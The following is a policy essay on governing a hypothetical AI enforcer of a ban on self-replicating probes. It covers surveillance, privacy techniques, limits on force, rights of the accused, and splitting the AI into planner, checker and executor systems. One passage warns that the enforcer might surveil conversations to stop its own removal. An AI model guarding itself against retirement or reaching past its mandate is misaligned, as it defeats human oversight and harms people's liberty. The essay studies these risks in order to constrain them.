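In Bostrom's thought experiment, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who may question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can replace it, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. Human supervisors and other software monitor the officers.

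Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose, and he does not say whether such a system would be good on balance. He does argue that it could be cheap. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, a hypothetical figure, monitoring all 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1% of global output. Bostrom thinks savings on police, courts and prisons might more than cover that.

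Staffing would not be much of an obstacle either. If the software referred one person in a thousand worldwide to an officer each day, and each case took ten minutes, the eight million cases would occupy about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. That is not many for a world police force. So expense will probably not protect anybody's privacy for long, and any limit has to come from the mandate or the equipment.

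### Why almost everyone flagged would be innocent

Suppose a system watches all 8 billion people for plots to release a pathogen. In a given year 100 people really are plotting, each on their own, and the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in a million. These numbers are invented, but the false-alarm rate is far better than that of most medical tests. The system still flags about 8,000 innocent people. Even if it also catches every plotter, the chance that a flagged person is guilty is

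100 / (100 + 8,000) ≈ 1.2%

Innocent people outnumber plotters by 80 million to one, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alarms than there are plots. If the software wrongly flags one in a million innocent people every day, rather than every year, it flags about 2.9 million annually.

Bostrom mentions an extreme policy of locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. All 8,100 people would meet that threshold. He also expects that, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The ratio here is only 80 to one, so a frightened public might accept this system unchanged.

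A second check can greatly raise the probability that a suspect is guilty. If it wrongly confirms one innocent person in a thousand and correctly confirms 95% of the plotters, 8 innocent people and 95 plotters remain. Each remaining suspect is then guilty with a probability of about 92%. But the check also misses five plotters, which is a lot if each of them could start a pandemic.

But the second check has to be independent of the first. Many of the people whom the software flags by mistake may be vaccine researchers, whose work resembles a weapons project. If the second check also confuses the two, it might confirm half of the innocent suspects, and the chance that a confirmed suspect is guilty would be only about 2%. A laboratory sample would be a better second check than another look at the same video.

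In a footnote, Bostrom suggests sending the anonymized video to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least 10 of them vote to investigate. If an innocent scene looks suspicious to 5% of the population, the chance of at least 10 such votes is about 3%. If it looks suspicious to 10%, the chance is about 55%. The vote therefore filters out unusual individual reactions but gives little protection against a common prejudice.

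The probe ban avoids most of this problem because it concerns facilities. If the solar system has 10,000 factories large enough to matter, software that wrongly flags one in a thousand each year produces ten false alarms, and inspectors can visit all ten. The software can be a thousand times less accurate than in the pandemic example and still affect very few people.

### Keeping information to its purpose

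The oldest safeguard is *purpose limitation*, a principle of European data protection law that bars anyone who collects information for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. The enforcer would take in everything its sensors recorded but could report only what concerned unlicensed probes. If a shipyard's records also revealed tax fraud, the enforcer would have to ignore it.

Purpose limitation fails when the holder of the information stops obeying it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call this the copy problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Once someone shares information, there is usually no technical limit on how the recipient uses it. Whoever defines the purpose can also broaden it. In 2020 Singapore's government told residents that their contact-tracing data would be used only to trace infections. A few months later it acknowledged that the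 police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and parliament then passed a law restricting this use to serious crimes.

Exceptions like this one are hard to resist because the new purpose is often good. Suppose a camera in the miners' shipyard records a murder. Most people would want the enforcer to hand over the recording. But once the mandate allows this, the enforcer has a reason to keep all its recordings in case one becomes useful, and to place cameras where murders happen. A strict ban on such exceptions would sometimes protect a murderer, but it may still be the better rule for an enforcer with sensors everywhere.

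### An inspector that forgets

One reader of the night-watchman essay proposed enforcing purpose limitation by erasing the inspector's memory. The reader argued that police may not search homes at random partly because they enforce many laws and could find a violation of an unrelated one. A force that enforced only a ban on self-replicating weapons might be allowed to search much more widely if it could never reveal anything else. Human inspectors can't forget on command, but an AI could examine a site, release an official report on the banned weapons, and then erase everything else it had learned there.

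Another reader replied that a promise to search only for bioweapons is "untrustworthy by default", and that even if the promise is true at first, the precedent will tempt people to search for other things. The reader conceded that a sufficiently transparent AI might reduce the problem. A third reader described a gentler approach, where biology laboratories agree to inspect one another, but this does little if the dangerous thing is cheap and easy to make, because its makers need not join.

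Researchers at Google propose a technical form of the forgetful inspector in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025). Parties who distrust each other agree beforehand on a model, a question, the permitted inputs and the permitted answers. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database but can answer only "YES" or "NO", and it keeps no memory between uses. To ensure this, the parties might X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put the chip in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and switch off the power to clear its memory.

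For the probe ban, the inputs would be the miners' designs, order books and camera footage, and the only output would be a single word. Those one-word answers can still reveal a great deal if somebody keeps changing the question. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one person among a million, since 2^20 is about 1.05 million. The mandate would therefore have to fix the question and limit how often anyone may ask it.

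Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Their guarantees rest on judgments about the model and its surroundings, whereas cryptographers can often prove theirs from mathematical assumptions. An eavesdropper might learn something from how long the machine takes or how much power it uses. In their test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, recognized only 14% of the correct solutions to a map-colouring puzzle. The best models of 2026 are far more capable, so competence is now less of an obstacle, but the hardware can still leak information.

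If the miners may examine the inspector model, they can check what it is built to detect, but they can also test disguises on their own copy until one works. Without that access, they have to take somebody's word for what it detects.

Forgetting also causes problems. Suppose one workshop builds a probe's engine and another, owned by the same people, builds the part that copies the probe. An inspector that remembers nothing between visits might clear both. And if it answers "YES" and then loses its memory, the miners cannot find out why it did. It might be better to erase everything after a "NO" but keep an encrypted copy after a "YES", which would open only with keys held by the miners and by an independent reviewer. To catch the two workshops, the enforcer needs a way to combine facts about many sites without keeping a file on each.

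### Answering one question and no others

*Structured transparency* is a general name for such methods. Trask and colleagues define it as enforcing standards, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. Their simplest example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what else is inside. A driver's licence, by contrast, can prove that its owner is old enough to enter a bar only by also showing everything else on the card. They call this the bundling problem.

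Cryptography can separate such facts. Suppose three companies own 20, 35 and 10 of the engines that a probe needs, and the enforcer wants to know only the total. Each company splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| Company | Engines | Piece for company A | Piece for company B | Piece for company C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −40 | 10 |
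| B | 35 | −15 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| Total | 65 | 40 | 15 | 10 |

Each company then announces only the total of the pieces it holds. The enforcer adds 40, 15 and 10 and gets 65, but no company has revealed its own number. This is a small example of *secure multi-party computation*. In principle the same approach works for any calculation, though complicated ones are slow.

The table also shows why hiding the inputs is not enough. If companies A and B share their figures, they can subtract their 55 engines from the published 65 and learn that C has 10. Trask and colleagues therefore distinguish input privacy, which protects the data during the calculation, from output privacy, which prevents anyone from working out the data from the result. The main tool for output privacy, *differential privacy*, typically adds random noise so that no single contributor makes much difference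 to the result. That suits statistics about a disease but not the probe ban, where the enforcer needs to find even a single hidden probe.

A company could also lie. If company C reports 10 engines but owns 40, the total will be wrong even though the calculation is correct. The remedy is to verify the inputs, for example with delivery records signed by the engine maker. This works for parts that people buy but not for parts they make in secret, so somebody would still have to visit workshops.

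Finally, someone has to decide who may change the question. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system will run. He sees no fundamental barrier to surveillance that does its official job well and is somewhat resistant to other uses, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

### What chemical weapons inspectors can see

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had to reconcile inspection with secrecy since 1997. By August 2025, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had carried out 4,891 inspections of the chemical industry in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), and all 72,304 tons of declared stockpiles had been destroyed.

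The convention provides *challenge inspections* for sites that a state has not declared, which any member may demand at short notice in any other member state. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. This is much stronger than the draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, under which every Council member has to consent.

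The accused state can still protect unrelated secrets through *managed access*. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, much as the dog reports only on explosives, or let the inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to settle their concerns by other means. It may take up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them in, while they watch the exits. A finished probe could be gone by then, though a chemical plant would probably still bear traces.

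No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. None did so even after the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) explains that the procedure dates from a different political environment. Governments have asked for improvised missions instead, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In March 2026 France and others formally requested clarification, a milder step under the same article of the convention, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

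Part of the reason may be that a challenge is a public accusation, and a government looks foolish if it makes one and finds nothing. An enforcer that inspected automatically would not have this problem, but it would also lose the restraint that keeps governments from inspecting one another for trivial reasons.

Syria shows how much a list of declared sites can leave out. It joined the convention in 2013. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but it never managed to verify that the declaration was complete. President Assad's government kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). After Assad fell in December 2024, weapons experts from the old regime told the new authorities about a site with undeclared items, according to the OPCW (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile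 purge* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014.

The experts' tip is a reason to protect informants. A mandate to reward engineers who report a secret probe, and to protect them afterwards, might uncover more than extra cameras would, without recording anything about anyone else. It would work badly against a lone plotter with a pathogen, because there would be no colleagues to report the plot.

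Money limits the OPCW too. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million ($91 million), largely because the United States had not paid, and warned that it might have to pause destruction work in Syria. Bostrom's tags, at $140 a person, would cost about 12,000 times that annual budget. Members who pay for inspections can keep them modest by withholding money, but one large member can also cripple them this way. An enforcer that earned its own income would have neither this limit nor this weakness.

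### Dissidents and graded scrutiny

Tools that find terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought raises this objection to its own proposal and concludes that nobody should currently trust any government with the power the proposal describes. The objection applies even to the probe ban, because the enforcer also has to guard against its own removal. Launching a probe requires a power plant, but a plan to disable the enforcer may begin as a conversation, and so may a lawful campaign to retire it. The enforcer could therefore end up monitoring people's conversations to protect itself, even if enforcing the ban only required it to watch factories.

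The privacy techniques do not prevent this by themselves. Trask and colleagues warn that a system can protect every input and output perfectly and still help its owner manipulate people, and they ask whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal for. A secret police force could use an inspector that answers only "YES" or "NO" to find out whether somebody planned to join a protest.

Forethought replies that the level of surveillance should depend on the harm at stake. Little is lost if lax surveillance lets a few people avoid their galactic taxes, but surveillance against vacuum decay has to be extremely robust because vacuum decay could destroy everything. Bostrom's argument similarly supports strong policing only of acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Both principles would forbid using freedom tags to catch tax evaders and would protect a party that campaigned peacefully against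 the enforcer.

But grading limits how the enforcer uses its sensors, not what they can do. If the strictest grade justifies a camera in every room, the cameras are still there under the laxest. Bostrom calls this kind of risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the state could switch on only with a warrant. The state might obey the law for years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people gained control of it. Bostrom answers that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. This answer is reasonable for pathogens, which could become a crisis within days, but poor for probes, because nobody can build them yet and there is time to design something less dangerous.

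The mandate could limit which sensors the enforcer has, as well as how it uses them. Instruments that measure a shipyard's heat, its power consumption and the mass of what leaves it cannot recognize a face or record a conversation. To spy on dissidents, the enforcer would have to install new equipment, which people might notice. This protection would hold even if the enforcer's purpose changed, as long as somebody could prove that the instruments contained no hidden microphones. Drafters of a pandemic ban have fewer such options. Air and sewage samplers can detect a pathogen without recording speech, but mostly after it has escaped. Detecting it earlier requires watching what people do with their hands in a room.

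## Limits on force, and the rights of those accused

When its sensors find a suspicious craft, the enforcer may have only days or hours to act. Courts usually work more slowly and act after an offence, when a trial establishes what happened and punishment or compensation follows. Punishment could not bring back a self-replicating probe, so the enforcer has to use force before the offence, and some of the people it stops would never have committed one.

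International law offers some support for acting early. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) rely on the precautionary principle, which says that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before taking preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. They conclude that states must regulate AI even though nobody knows how likely it is to cause human extinction. The same reasoning would support licensing probes before anyone has proved them dangerous. But regulating an activity on incomplete evidence is different from treating a particular person as a violator on such evidence, and using force can be as irreversible as launching a probe.

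### Acting before a court has ruled

American courts are especially suspicious of early intervention against speech. They call an order that forbids publication a *prior restraint*, and the government must overcome a "heavy presumption" against it. In 1971 the government failed to do so, and newspapers went on publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Fear of irreversible harm did overcome the presumption in 1979, when a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would restrict the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. The order achieved little, because a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case after six months.

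The Supreme Court's rules for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) are a useful model for the enforcer. A censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove the case, may hold the film back only briefly in the meantime, and must get a quick ruling. Under similar rules, the enforcer could hold a ship for a week, for example, but would have to release it if no court had approved the hold by then.

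Courts in most fields can also order *interim measures*, which keep things as they are until the judges decide the case. The International Court of Justice requires a plausible claim and an urgent risk of irreparable harm. In 1999 it told the United States not to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while it considered whether American officials had violated his right to consular help. Arizona executed him the same day, and the court later ruled that its order had been binding. An interim order would likewise fail against a determined launcher unless force backed it, and against an enforcer that chose to ignore it.

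The American judge Richard Posner expressed the choice as a formula in 1986. Let *P* be the probability that the party asking for the order is right, *H* the harm that party suffers if the court wrongly refuses, and *D* the harm the other side suffers if the court wrongly grants it. The court should grant the order if

*P* × *H* > (1 − *P*) × *D*

The formula works well for disputes between companies but would do little to restrain an enforcer. Suppose a month's delay costs the mining cooperative $1 million and an escaped probe would do $1 trillion of damage. The enforcer could ground any ship with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being an illegal probe, and could do so again the next month. The mandate therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence that stays the same however large the feared harm is, and a limit on how often the enforcer may renew an order.

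### Proportionality for a single ship

The four steps of proportionality from the Canadian *Oakes* case apply to a single act of enforcement as well as to a whole ban. Suppose the miners have built an uncrewed ship and declared that it will fly to Neptune. The ship leaves in ten days, carrying equipment for processing ore and more fuel than the trip needs. The miners have no interstellar licence. The enforcer estimates a 30% chance that the ship is an illegal probe.

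The measure must first have a legitimate aim. Preventing an unlicensed launch is legitimate, but punishing the cooperative for campaigning against the enforcer is not. The enforcer should have to record its aim when it acts, so that it can't substitute a better one later.

Disabling the engine would pass the second step, suitability, because it would stop the launch. Freezing the cooperative's savings would not, because the ship is already finished.

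Disabling the engine may still fail the third step, necessity, because milder measures could work. An inspector could spend a day finding out whether the equipment can copy itself, or the miners could unload the extra fuel. There is time for both if ten days remain, but the enforcer may have to disable the engine if only ten minutes remain. An enforcer that watched the ship for a month and acted at the last moment would have caused the emergency by waiting.

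The European Court of Human Rights dealt with such a case in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish paramilitary group, believing they were about to detonate a car bomb by remote control. The suspects were carrying no detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, but found by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar instead of stopping them at the border. Whoever reviews the enforcer's use of force should likewise examine the weeks before it as well as the final seconds.

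The last step weighs the benefit of using force against the harm it would do. Suppose the only way to stop the ship is to cut off power to an asteroid settlement where 3,000 people need it to breathe. That would be a monstrous response to a 30% suspicion, but an enforcer that only multiplies probabilities by harms will find it proportionate if the feared harm is large enough. Some rights are therefore exempt from weighing. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) explains that most human rights are *qualified*, so a court may balance them against other rights or the public interest, while a few are *absolute*. The right not to be tortured is absolute, so the enforcer could not torture an engineer to find a second probe, however many lives were at stake.

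### A ladder of force

A mandate could turn the necessity step into a ladder, in which the enforcer needs stronger evidence for each more harmful measure. One version might look like this:

| Measure | Cost to someone innocent | What the enforcer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Worry and some delay | A specific reason for suspicion |
| Denial of materials | Lost time and business | A link between these materials and a planned launch |
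| Disabling equipment | Repairs and perhaps a missed launch date | Strong evidence, and no time for an inspection |
| Detention | Loss of liberty | Strong evidence against this person, which a judge checks within days |
| Lethal force | Death | An immediate threat to life that nothing milder can stop |

A warning is the mildest measure, but it also gives a guilty crew a reason to hurry. If the ship could leave within minutes, the enforcer may have to skip the warning, though it could still lock the engine and then explain why. Denying materials is slower and may affect bystanders, since a ban on selling reactor parts to the miners could leave the rest of their settlement short of power. The order of severity is not fixed either, since an engineer might prefer an hour's detention to losing a ship for a year.

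Detention often achieves little against machines, because an automatic launcher still works when its owners are in jail. Detaining someone who is carrying a pathogen makes more sense. In *Brogan v. United Kingdom* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that even terrorism suspects must see a judge sooner than four days and six hours after their arrest. A judge would be particularly important if the suspicion came from mass surveillance. In the earlier pandemic example, only about 1.2% of the people the software flagged were guilty, which might justify a second check but not detention.

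In 1990 the United Nations adopted a standard that allows police to kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. Under this standard, if the probe ban exists only to stop a land grab, the enforcer may not kill anyone to stop an escaping probe, because the probe threatens nobody's life. Killing could be lawful only if the probe itself were deadly. The mandate's stated purpose therefore affects how much force the enforcer may use.

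### Destroying weapons without hurting people

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes limiting the force its AI would use. If Russia ignored a warning not to invade Poland, for example, the AI would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring humans. According to the essay, a rational government would probably back down at the warning, so the AI would seldom need to destroy anything.

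Destroying equipment without hurting people is sometimes possible today. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli creation, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing how fast they spun. Nobody reported any injuries. But even this precise attack affected people who had nothing to do with the plant, because the worm also spread to tens of thousands of other computers.

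An uncrewed probe in dock is an almost ideal target because the AI can break its engine while the engineers are asleep. A tank is harder because it has a crew, though the AI might ruin its engine or cut off its fuel. Disabling a fighter jet in flight endangers the pilot, and a submarine's crew need its machinery to breathe. A weaponized virus may already be inside someone's body.

A promise never to injure people would be hardest to keep during a genocide. The night watchman AI is supposed to prevent genocide, but many of the killers in Rwanda in 1994 used machetes. The AI could not destroy every farm tool in a country, so it would have to restrain the killers physically, and it might injure some of them. A better rule would be to avoid injuring people wherever possible, but the AI would then have to make all the judgments that the original promise seemed to avoid.

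Violators could also exploit the promise never to endanger anyone aboard a ship, since the miners could protect their probe by giving it a passenger. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the air force may not shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers aboard, even to save people on the ground. The court's reasons did not extend to a plane carrying only the attackers. A mandate could similarly distinguish between a hostage and a volunteer who knows the ship is illegal. But the enforcer may not be able to tell which one is aboard, so it is far safer to stop the probe before anyone boards.

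The essay also considers a weaker night watchman that would rely on diplomacy instead of shooting down missiles, in case countries refuse to give it the means to do more. It would probably injure nobody, but it could not stop a government that ignored it.

### Kadi and the global blacklist

Courts have had to decide whether and how a person can challenge a worldwide enforcement list, though none has yet had to review an AI's use of force. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people it associated with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida or the Taliban. All UN members had to freeze the assets of anyone on the list, and the European Union froze Kadi's within days. Nobody had charged him with a crime, shown him the evidence or given him a hearing, and the UN offered no court where he could challenge his listing.

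Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2005 the lower court held that it could hardly review a measure the Security Council had required. In 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed. It said it was reviewing the EU's own regulation, not the UN's resolution, and that EU measures must respect fundamental rights wherever they originate. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard and to effective judicial review, and had unjustifiably restricted his right to property.

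The judges also accepted that the EU could not warn Kadi before the first freeze, because he might have moved the money. But it had to give him its reasons when it froze his assets or as soon as possible afterwards. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could repair its procedure before he got his assets back.

The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. He sued again. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons is well founded, and that the authorities have to prove it. If the authorities can't show the accused the evidence for security reasons, the court can examine it, consider whether a summary would be enough, and give the evidence less weight if the accused could not answer it. The court found one allegation against Kadi too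 vague and the others unsupported by evidence. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after almost eleven years.

By then the UN had its own review procedure. The Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009, partly in response to such cases, to examine requests for removal from this one list and recommend whether to grant them. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove somebody has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee's members unanimously reject it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. By May 2024 the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson.

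By March 2025 the procedure had produced 105 decisions, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The committee had granted 72 requests, or about 69%, and refused 33. That rate does not measure how much of the list is wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also asks whether there are grounds for listing someone now, so a former militant who has changed can succeed. But other people on the list may never apply because they do not know that they can.

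The procedure has serious weaknesses. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) says that people have no due process when the committee first lists them and that the office lacks full autonomy. The Ombudsperson later had to cancel an interview with an applicant for lack of money, which delayed the case by two months. Lionel Dumont came off the list in February 2025, nearly 14 months after the office accepted his application in December 2023. Such a delay would be long even for a grounded ship, and it would be intolerable for an innocent person in a cell.

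### What an enforcer could take from Kadi

The *Kadi* judgments suggest how an enforcer could act by surprise and still respect the accused. It could disable the miners' engine without warning but would then have to tell them what it had done and why. The notice would have to reach the miners themselves, which the UN's procedure for sanctions listings does not ensure. Under a 2015 resolution, according to the Charity & Security Network, UN officials notify the listed person's government within three working days and publish a summary of the reasons.

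The reasons must be specific enough to answer. "Your ship threatens the probe ban" gives the miners nothing to dispute, whereas "your ship carries twice the fuel it needs for Neptune" lets them explain that they plan to sell the surplus there. Since 2024, applicants to the Ombudsperson have received almost the whole report on their case, with only security-sensitive passages blacked out. The enforcer could similarly tell the miners what a sensor measured without revealing its position. The reviewers would see everything and disregard any measurement that the miners had no fair chance to contest.

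Kadi could win in Europe because the UN had no police or banks of its own and needed governments to freeze his money. European judges could stop the EU from applying the UN list, even though they could not change the list itself. An enforcer that controls its own machines does not depend on anyone else to carry out its decisions, so a court would need some other means of making it comply.

### Predicting the verdict before acting

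Even a perfect review cannot help someone the enforcer has already killed. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that an AI predict, before acting, whether a particular court would find that its plan violated human rights, and drop the plan if the risk was too high. The court would then need to hear only a small minority of cases. Its rulings would be the standard for correct predictions, and the AI could also learn from legislation, legal literature and past cases, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

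The proposal covers only negative rights, such as the rights to life and property. Positive rights, such as the right to education, oblige somebody to provide something. Bajgar and Horenovsky see no reason why every AI should have to provide health care or pensions, and they expect countries to agree more easily on negative rights. Negative rights also suit a narrow mandate, because an AI can respect them without taking on new tasks.

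The AI would subtract a penalty from the value of any plan that might violate a right. Let *R* be the most the AI can gain from its main task. For a right that the AI should respect with probability at least *p*, Bajgar and Horenovsky set the penalty at *R*/*p*. This looks like a mistake, because if *p* is 99.9%, the penalty is barely larger than *R*, and a plan with a 90% chance of violating the right could still score better than doing nothing. The penalty should be *R*/(1 − *p*), which here is 1,000 times *R*. A plan with more than a 0.1% chance of violating the right would then score worse than doing nothing.

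Even with this correction, the scheme depends on accurate estimates. An enforcer that mistakes a 1% risk for a 0.05% risk would go ahead. Past verdicts may also mislead, because courts rule only on acts that somebody has challenged. If people never learn of the enforcer's secret operations, the AI will have no rulings on them to learn from.

Bajgar and Horenovsky designed the scheme for civilian AI and expressly excluded military and other security uses. This matters because an ordinary AI can usually refrain from acting when it is unsure, while an enforcer that refrains may let a probe escape. An enforcer's job also includes interfering with liberty and property. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, could replace human rights in some of the excluded cases. Police law would be a better model for the probe ban, since the laws of war let soldiers kill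 enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat.

### The minimum rights

A mandate that applied these lessons would give everyone at least the following rights:

- to ask in advance whether a planned craft needs a licence, and to rely on the answer;
- to be free from torture in all circumstances, and from intentional killing except where nothing else can stop an immediate threat to life;
- to receive notice and specific reasons as soon as surprise is no longer necessary;
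- to see the evidence, or a summary detailed enough to answer if the evidence must stay secret;
- to have a lawyer, and technical help good enough to challenge the enforcer's analysis;
- to a prompt hearing before somebody other than the enforcer, who has to prove its case;
- to automatic release of people and property if no ruling comes in time;
- to correction of the record, return of property and compensation after a mistake.

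The last right requires compensation and a finding of error, and the UN procedure provides neither. The Ombudsperson considers only whether there are grounds to list someone now, not whether the original decision was right, so even a successful applicant gets no ruling that the listing was wrong. EU courts can award damages, but only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company that the EU had wrongly put on a sanctions list, received €50,000 of the millions it claimed.

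That standard would be too strict for an enforcer that has to act on suspicion. The enforcer may make no legal error when it disables a ship that has a 30% chance of being illegal, yet the owners are probably innocent. English courts have a better model. A company that asks for an interim injunction normally has to promise to compensate the other side if the order turns out to have been unjustified, even if it asked in good faith. Nozick's principle of compensation, by contrast, requires payment even when the restriction is correct.

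The cost of compensation would depend on how readily the enforcer acts. Suppose it disables 100 ships, each with a 30% chance of being illegal, and each innocent owner loses $10 million. About 70 owners are innocent, so compensating them costs about $700 million. If the enforcer acts only when it is 90% sure, about 10 of every 100 owners are innocent and the cost falls to about $100 million, but more probes may escape. As with Nozick's compensation, those who demand the ban should pay. Owners who disguised a harmless ship as a probe should get nothing.

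### Whether digital minds have these rights

The proposals differ on whether any of these protections cover minds that run on computers. Dalrymple's night watchman may count AIs among its citizens. The 2025 night-watchman essay doesn't mention digital minds, and its promise covers only humans. Forethought's ban on astronomical suffering might protect vast numbers of digital minds, if they can suffer, but it would do little for a single one.

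Bajgar and Horenovsky tie protection to international consensus, which currently does not include digital minds. They expect such minds may gain rights later and say they do not mean to exclude them permanently. Their approach makes agreement easier, but a digital mind capable of suffering would go unprotected until enough humans accepted that it could suffer.

A digital mind could have procedural rights even if nobody knows whether it is conscious. The Ombudsperson's procedure has taken 28 entities off the UN list as well as 67 people, and nobody thinks that a company or a charity is conscious. A digital mind could likewise have a representative, receive reasons and get a hearing.

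Force is a harder problem because, if a conscious mind pilots the miners' probe, destroying the probe's computer might count as killing. Exempting every ship with such a pilot would be as easy to exploit as exempting every ship with a human passenger, and a digital volunteer might take almost no resources to copy. The enforcer could instead pause the pilot and preserve its memory until a hearing. If the pilot turned out to be conscious, the enforcer would have detained it without killing it.

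## Dividing the enforcer and reviewing its decisions

Most of these rights give the miners little protection unless somebody else can hear their case and overrule the enforcer. States handle this problem by dividing power among bodies that can resist one another. An enforcer could likewise consist of several AI systems, or answer to a court.

### Means and motives

The classic argument for dividing power comes from the French philosopher Montesquieu. In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he observed that everyone who holds power tends to abuse it, and concluded that "power should be a check to power". He distinguished making laws, carrying them out and judging individual cases, and thought that liberty ends when one person or body does all three. An undivided enforcer would do at least two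 of these, since it would judge the miners' ship illegal and then disable it. If it read its mandate loosely, it would be making law as well.

Separate offices are not enough to divide power if their members all come from the same group. In Venice one council made the laws, another carried them out and a third judged cases, but all their members were nobles. Montesquieu thought the three councils amounted to almost a single power.

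*Federalist 51*, probably written by Madison, argues that the separation also requires each department to have "a will of its own", so each should have as little say as possible in choosing the other departments' members or setting their pay. Each department's officials also need the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so.

A digital key could give an AI the means to check another AI. The machines that disable launchers might work only when two systems have signed the order, much as two officers must turn their keys to launch a nuclear missile. Giving an AI the motive is harder. An official defends her office partly because her career depends on it, whereas an AI has whatever motives its training gave it. Designers could use this by training one system to care only about whether another stays within the mandate. But if the same company trains both, its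 mistakes and secret loyalties may end up in both.

Human officials also often lack the motive to check each other. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes described American government as a "separation of parties, not powers". The Constitutionalist (2021), a politics blog, uses their phrase to explain why members of Congress mostly resist presidents of the other party. Drutman (2018), in *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, attributes this to elections, because members share a party brand with their own party's president and so go easy on that president. For AI systems, the equivalent of a party is whoever trains or owns them, so two systems with separate offices but the same owner would probably check each other about as weakly as Congress checks a president whose party controls it.

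### Planner, checker and executor

Suppose the miners' Neptune ship will leave in ten hours with its ore-processing equipment and surplus fuel, and an AI wants to disable its engine.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests dividing the work roughly as the US government does. One system (call it the planner) decides what to do, a checker verifies that the decision falls within the mandate, and an executor carries it out. In this case, the planner orders the executor to disable the engine, but the checker refuses to approve the order because nobody has inspected the equipment, so the executor does nothing and the ship leaves.

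Montesquieu expected that powers able to block one another would tend towards "repose or inaction", but thought that events would force them to move together. A launch doesn't force anyone to agree, because the ship leaves if they deadlock. The mandate therefore has to specify what happens in a deadlock. It could let the executor lock the engine for 24 hours while an inspector looks inside, after which the ship could leave unless the checker approves a longer hold.

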